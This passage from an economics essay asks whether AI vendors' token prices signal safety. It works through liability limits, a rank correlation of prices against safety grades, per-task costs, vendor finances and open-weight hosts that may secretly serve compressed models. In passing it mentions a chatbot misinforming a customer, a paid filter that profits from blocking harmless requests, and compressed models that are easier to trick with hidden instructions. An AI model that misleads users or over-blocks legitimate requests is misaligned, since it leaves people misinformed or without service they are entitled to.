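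Anthropic has agreed to pay a sum of that order once, in 2025, when it settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion with authors whose books it had copied. The amount depended on the number of books, not on how many tokens Anthropic sold, so it did not raise the cost of serving the next customer.

Small, frequent claims affect unit costs more directly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812 (roughly US$600) to a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. At 500 requests per million tokens, one such payment for every 3 million requests would add 10 cents to the cost of each million tokens. But Air Canada paid, so a similar claim would raise an AI vendor's costs only if its business customer could recover the money from the vendor.

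Most people would not go to a tribunal over $600. Daughety and Reinganum list unfiled claims, the difficulty of proving causation or fault, and caps on damages as reasons liability may be much weaker in practice than the law provides. If the law requires full compensation, but only 60 per cent of injured buyers file a claim and 80 per cent of those can prove their case, the liability share is 48 per cent, just too low for the careful vendor to be cheaper. A cap of less than $5 on each $10 accident would have the same effect.

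Delay also weakens liability, because a vendor that discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year treats a 75 per cent share payable in five years like a 47 per cent share payable now.

Bankruptcy limits payments most when the harm is greatest. The 1995 model assumes that claims over one product can't bankrupt the firm. But suppose an AI disaster would do $50 billion of damage, and that a careful vendor has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one each year and a careless vendor a 1 per cent chance. Each sells a billion units a year. If both could pay in full, the risk would add 5 cents a unit to the careful vendor's costs and 50 cents to the careless vendor's. If the careless vendor has only $500 million to lose, the risk adds only half a cent a unit to its costs. A careful vendor that could pay in full would then have the higher full unit cost, and its careless rival could undercut it.

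## AI prices compared with measured safety

Among four large American AI vendors, those with better safety scores charge more. They would charge no more than the others if careful vendors had lower full unit costs and proved it by undercutting their rivals.

The safety scores in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The prices are for one million tokens on each vendor's leading model. Vendors charge separately for input (the text a customer sends) and output (the text the model writes). The "typical mix" is three input tokens for each output token, as when an insurer sends a 1,500-token claim and gets a 500-token reply.

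| Vendor and model | Date of price | Input | Output | Typical mix | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 21 November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $16 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 21 November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $16 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 December 2026 | $4 | $20 | $8 | 2.01 (C) |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.7 | 23 October 2026 | $2 | $6 | $3 | 0.65 (F) |

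The prices are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, SpaceXAI's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list. The Index lists SpaceXAI as xAI. Google charged half price for Gemini 4 Carbon until 30 November, but using the promotional price would not change the order.

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the more expensive vendor is always the safer one, and −1 if the cheaper vendor always is. Anthropic and OpenAI tie for the highest price, so each gets a price rank of 1.5. The calculation uses each vendor's distance from the average rank, 2.5.

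| Vendor | Price rank | Safety rank | Price rank − 2.5 | Safety rank − 2.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.5 | 1 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1.50 |
| OpenAI | 1.5 | 2 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| Google | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| SpaceXAI | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The products add up to 4.5. The squared distances add up to 4.5 for price and 5 for safety, so the correlation is

4.5 / √(4.5 × 5) = 0.95

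A correlation of 0.95 is nearly as high as possible, but four vendors are too few to rule out chance. Of the 12 different ways to match these four prices to the four vendors, one gives 0.95 and another gives −0.95, so chance alone would produce a correlation this strong, positive or negative, one time in six. Even with six vendors, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

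### Company grades and individual models

Each score in the table describes a whole company, while each price is for a single model. In its GPT-6 range, OpenAI charged $10 for input and $50 for output on Astra, the largest model, and 10 cents and 50 cents on Luna, the smallest. Both models get the same company score. The correlation would fall from 0.95 to 0.4 if the table used Luna's price for OpenAI, and to 0.8 if it used the price of the mid-sized GPT-6.2 Sol.

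The mid-sized models are also closer to the insurer's choice at the start, between one vendor at $3 per million tokens and another at $4. In the typical mix, GPT-6.2 Sol costs $4, while Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen each cost $3. One of the $3 models comes from a company with a C and the other from a company with an F, and the insurer could not have told which was which from the price.

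The vendors' models also differ in ability. Anthropic reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 per cent on a test of automated business tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 per cent, although Fable costs twice as much per token. On a test of real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work 41.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 per cent for the older GPT-6 Astra. Buyers may pay $16 for ability without considering safety. A fair test of Heinsalu's theory would compare AI models that do the same job equally well.

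The Index is only a rough measure of the safety an insurer cares about. Its 37 indicators include whistleblowing policies, military work and plans for preventing human extinction. Only one indicator, user privacy, deals directly with the risk that a system will expose customers' data. The most relevant of the Index's six domains is "current harms", which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and past incidents. Anthropic got a B− in that domain, OpenAI and Google a C, and SpaceXAI an F. The correlation between price and these grades is 0.83.

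The panel relied mainly on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one, and that it can't verify companies' claims. SpaceXAI did not answer the Index's survey, and answering it is one of the indicators. Some of the gap between SpaceXAI and the other three may therefore reflect how much it discloses.

The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models in the table. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

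### The price of a finished task

Two models with the same price per token can cost a buyer very different amounts for the same work, because one may use many more tokens than the other. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The price per token had fallen by only 20 per cent, so the new model must have used less than about 42 per cent as many tokens, although a larger cut in the price of cached input (text the model has already processed) may account for part of the saving.

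OpenAI also says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on this test at 5 per cent of the cost, although the two models cost the same per token. If that ratio held for all work, and Google's and SpaceXAI's models used as many tokens as Fable, OpenAI would be the cheapest of the four vendors per task, and the correlation between price and safety would be 0.4. But the comparison is OpenAI's own and covers only one test, and Fable's results leave out nine tasks in which a substitute model was used.

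*GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) gives independent cost figures for a much smaller task. Willison, a programmer, asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and records the cost of each drawing. The cost depends heavily on how much effort the customer chooses to have the model put into its answer.

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37¢ | 11.55¢ | 2.41¢ |
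| Extra high | 33.85¢ | 17.70¢ | 6.74¢ |
| Maximum | 63.21¢ | 88.71¢ | 13.69¢ |

A drawing by the new Astra model cost 37 per cent less than one by the old model at high effort, but 40 per cent more at maximum effort, despite the new model's lower price per token. One drawing at each setting is weak evidence about the average job, but moving from high to maximum effort made the new model's drawing nearly eight times as expensive.

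Failed attempts also add to the cost. If a freelance project cost $10 to attempt with either model, the success rates Anthropic reports would imply a cost of about $24 per acceptable project with Fable 5.2 and $48 with GPT-6 Astra.

So even with a published price list, the insurer still has to compare the systems by running its own claims through each one and counting the tokens and the mistakes.

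### Why prices fell in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September at $10 for input and $50 for output, the same prices Anthropic charged for Fable 5. By late November both companies had released new versions at $8 and $40. OpenAI had also halved the price of its mid-sized model, from $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol to $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol.

Competition for business customers was one cause of the lower prices. The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to win more of these customers, and that its business sales doubled in the third quarter. Greater efficiency was another cause. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises that both models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

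Some of the lower prices were temporary. During a promotion on Gemini 4 Carbon, Google refunded half of what customers spent, and the price doubled when the promotion ended. Google is also charging half price for several of its smaller Flash models until the end of December.

Elsewhere, prices per token have risen from one model to the next. SpaceXAI charges $2.50 per million output tokens for Grok 4.3 and $6 for Grok 4.5 and later versions. Google Cloud lists Gemini 3 Flash preview at 50 cents per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and Gemini 3.5 Flash at $1.50 and $9. The newer models may be worth the higher prices, but these price lists don't show all vendors undercutting one another until prices approach cost.

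OpenAI introduced stricter safeguards against hacking alongside its November price cut, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). The company said these safeguards might interfere with some legitimate security research.

The Future of Life Institute found that by June, before the autumn price cuts, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause development on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Some cited what competitors might do. This looks like a race to the bottom in standards, but the pledges concerned the pace of development rather than prices.

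### How far prices are from costs

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it lost more than a dollar for every dollar it took in, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, 金融界 reports, and is not the same as the cash OpenAI spent.

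A loss of this size doesn't prove that OpenAI sells tokens for less than they cost to serve. Its adjusted costs for the quarter were $20.9 billion, including research, training, salaries and free users. It would be selling tokens below cost on average only if more than $10 billion of that total, or 48 per cent, went on serving paying customers. In October 2025, running its models for paying users took about 30 per cent of revenue. At that rate, serving them would have cost about $3 billion in the quarter, although the proportion may have changed since.

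A vendor can also lose money on some sales while profiting on average. If serving a million tokens costs $2, a subscriber who pays $200 a month and uses 150 million tokens costs the vendor $300, a loss of $100. Lighter users may more than make up for that loss. Buyers can't see which customers a vendor loses money on, so they can't work out its unit cost from a subscription price.

Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same price per token for their leading models, but their finances differ greatly. Dina reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter, an operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent, compared with −109 per cent at OpenAI. The revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, but this difference is far too small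 to explain the gap in margins. The gap probably has more to do with how much each company spends on things other than serving customers.

Anthropic's prices are probably still far too high to signal care. In the first half of 2026, it spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving tokens. If that average applied to its leading model, a million tokens in the typical mix would cost $3 to serve. Anthropic charged $20 for them before the November cut and $16 after it. A careless rival that spent twice as much on serving, or $6, could match the $16 price and still make $10.

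The same estimate suggests that safeguards explain little of the better-rated vendors' higher prices. On a serving cost of $3, Anthropic's newer classifiers would add about 3 cents. Monitoring as heavy as OpenAI's internal system would add 20 per cent, or 60 cents. Fable 5.2 costs $8 more than Gemini 4 Carbon, so even the heavier system would account for less than a tenth of the difference.

### Discounts, free services and extra charges

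Large customers often pay less than the list price. Google offers them volume discounts, and Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) distinguishes list prices from promotional ones. A customer that negotiated more than 50 per cent off Fable 5.2 would pay less for it than Google's list price for Gemini 4 Carbon. Large customers put the most pressure on careless vendors, but their prices are the hardest for outsiders to see.

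A low price may also just mean that the customer is willing to wait. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges half the standard rate when it can process requests in batches, twice the rate for faster answers, and three times the rate for the fastest. The same model therefore costs from $8 to $48 per million tokens in the typical mix.

Careful and careless vendors can both offer free services if users are valuable in other ways. OpenAI, for example, has shown advertisements in ChatGPT since February 2026. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that the advertisements were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, which is about 2 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

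Google uses content from developers on the free tier of its Gemini service to improve its products, but does not use paying customers' content this way. An insurer handling medical details should therefore avoid the free tier. Google states this difference in its terms, so the insurer doesn't have to infer it from the price.

All four vendors charge 10 per cent extra to process requests in a particular region, which some customers need for legal or security reasons. A contract can specify where the processing happens, so vendors can openly sell this protection as an extra. Because all four charge the same percentage, customers can't use the surcharge to tell which vendor is best at keeping data safe.

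Protecting outsiders can also mean keeping more of a customer's data. By default, Anthropic stores customers' inputs to its Fable models for 30 days to look for misuse. This may help prevent cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it also leaves an insurer's records on Anthropic's systems for that time. Anthropic is preparing an alternative that would monitor data stored on the customer's own systems.

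In one of its services, SpaceXAI adds a fee of 5 cents for each forbidden request that it stops before the model answers. A 2,000-token request in the typical mix costs 0.6 cents, so the fee is about eight times the price of an ordinary answer. The fee gives SpaceXAI a financial reason to screen requests, but less reason to fix a filter that blocks harmless ones. If the filter wrongly blocked 0.38 per cent of requests, the increase Anthropic measured with its first classifiers, SpaceXAI would collect an extra 9.5 cents per million tokens.

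### When a host can swap the model

Developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral let anyone download many of their models. Dozens of companies can then run the same "open-weight" model on their own chips and sell access to it. These hosts sell nearly identical products, so competition between them should push prices close to unit cost.

When a company hosts a model that another company developed, the safety of the service depends on both. The host stores the customer's data, chooses which filters to run and may have altered the model. DeepSeek's F in the Index is therefore weak evidence of how well another company running DeepSeek's model protects an insurer's records.

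Hosts can also save money by serving something cheaper to run than what they advertise. They can store the model's numbers less precisely, so it needs fewer chips but may be less accurate. They can also cut its reasoning short or send some requests to a smaller model. Anthropic openly sends many biology and cybersecurity questions for Fable 5.2 to its less capable Opus models, but a host that secretly rerouted requests could be hard to catch.

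In this market the better product costs more to supply, so a very low price is a warning. Suppose most hosts spend 90 cents per million tokens to serve the full model and 50 cents to serve a compressed version. They would lose money selling the full model at 70 cents. But suppose 10 hosts have chips cheap enough to serve the full model for 60 cents, while 20 others secretly serve the compressed version. If all 30 charge 70 cents, a buyer who picks one of them at random has a two-thirds chance of getting the compressed version.

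A higher price doesn't prove that a host is serving the full model either. A host that serves the compressed version could charge 95 cents like its honest rivals and make 45 cents on each sale, compared with their 5 cents. Buyers therefore have to test for substitution themselves by putting the same questions to the host and to a copy of the model they know is genuine.

A small trial will often miss the difference. If the full model is right 90 per cent of the time and the compressed version 87 per cent, a buyer needs to ask each about 1,800 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. The insurer's trial on a few hundred old claims would probably miss it. Comparing the wording of the answers, as well as whether they are right, can reveal a swap with fewer questions. Either test could still miss a loss of safety, because a compressed model might handle ordinary claims just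 as well but be easier to trick with instructions hidden in a document.
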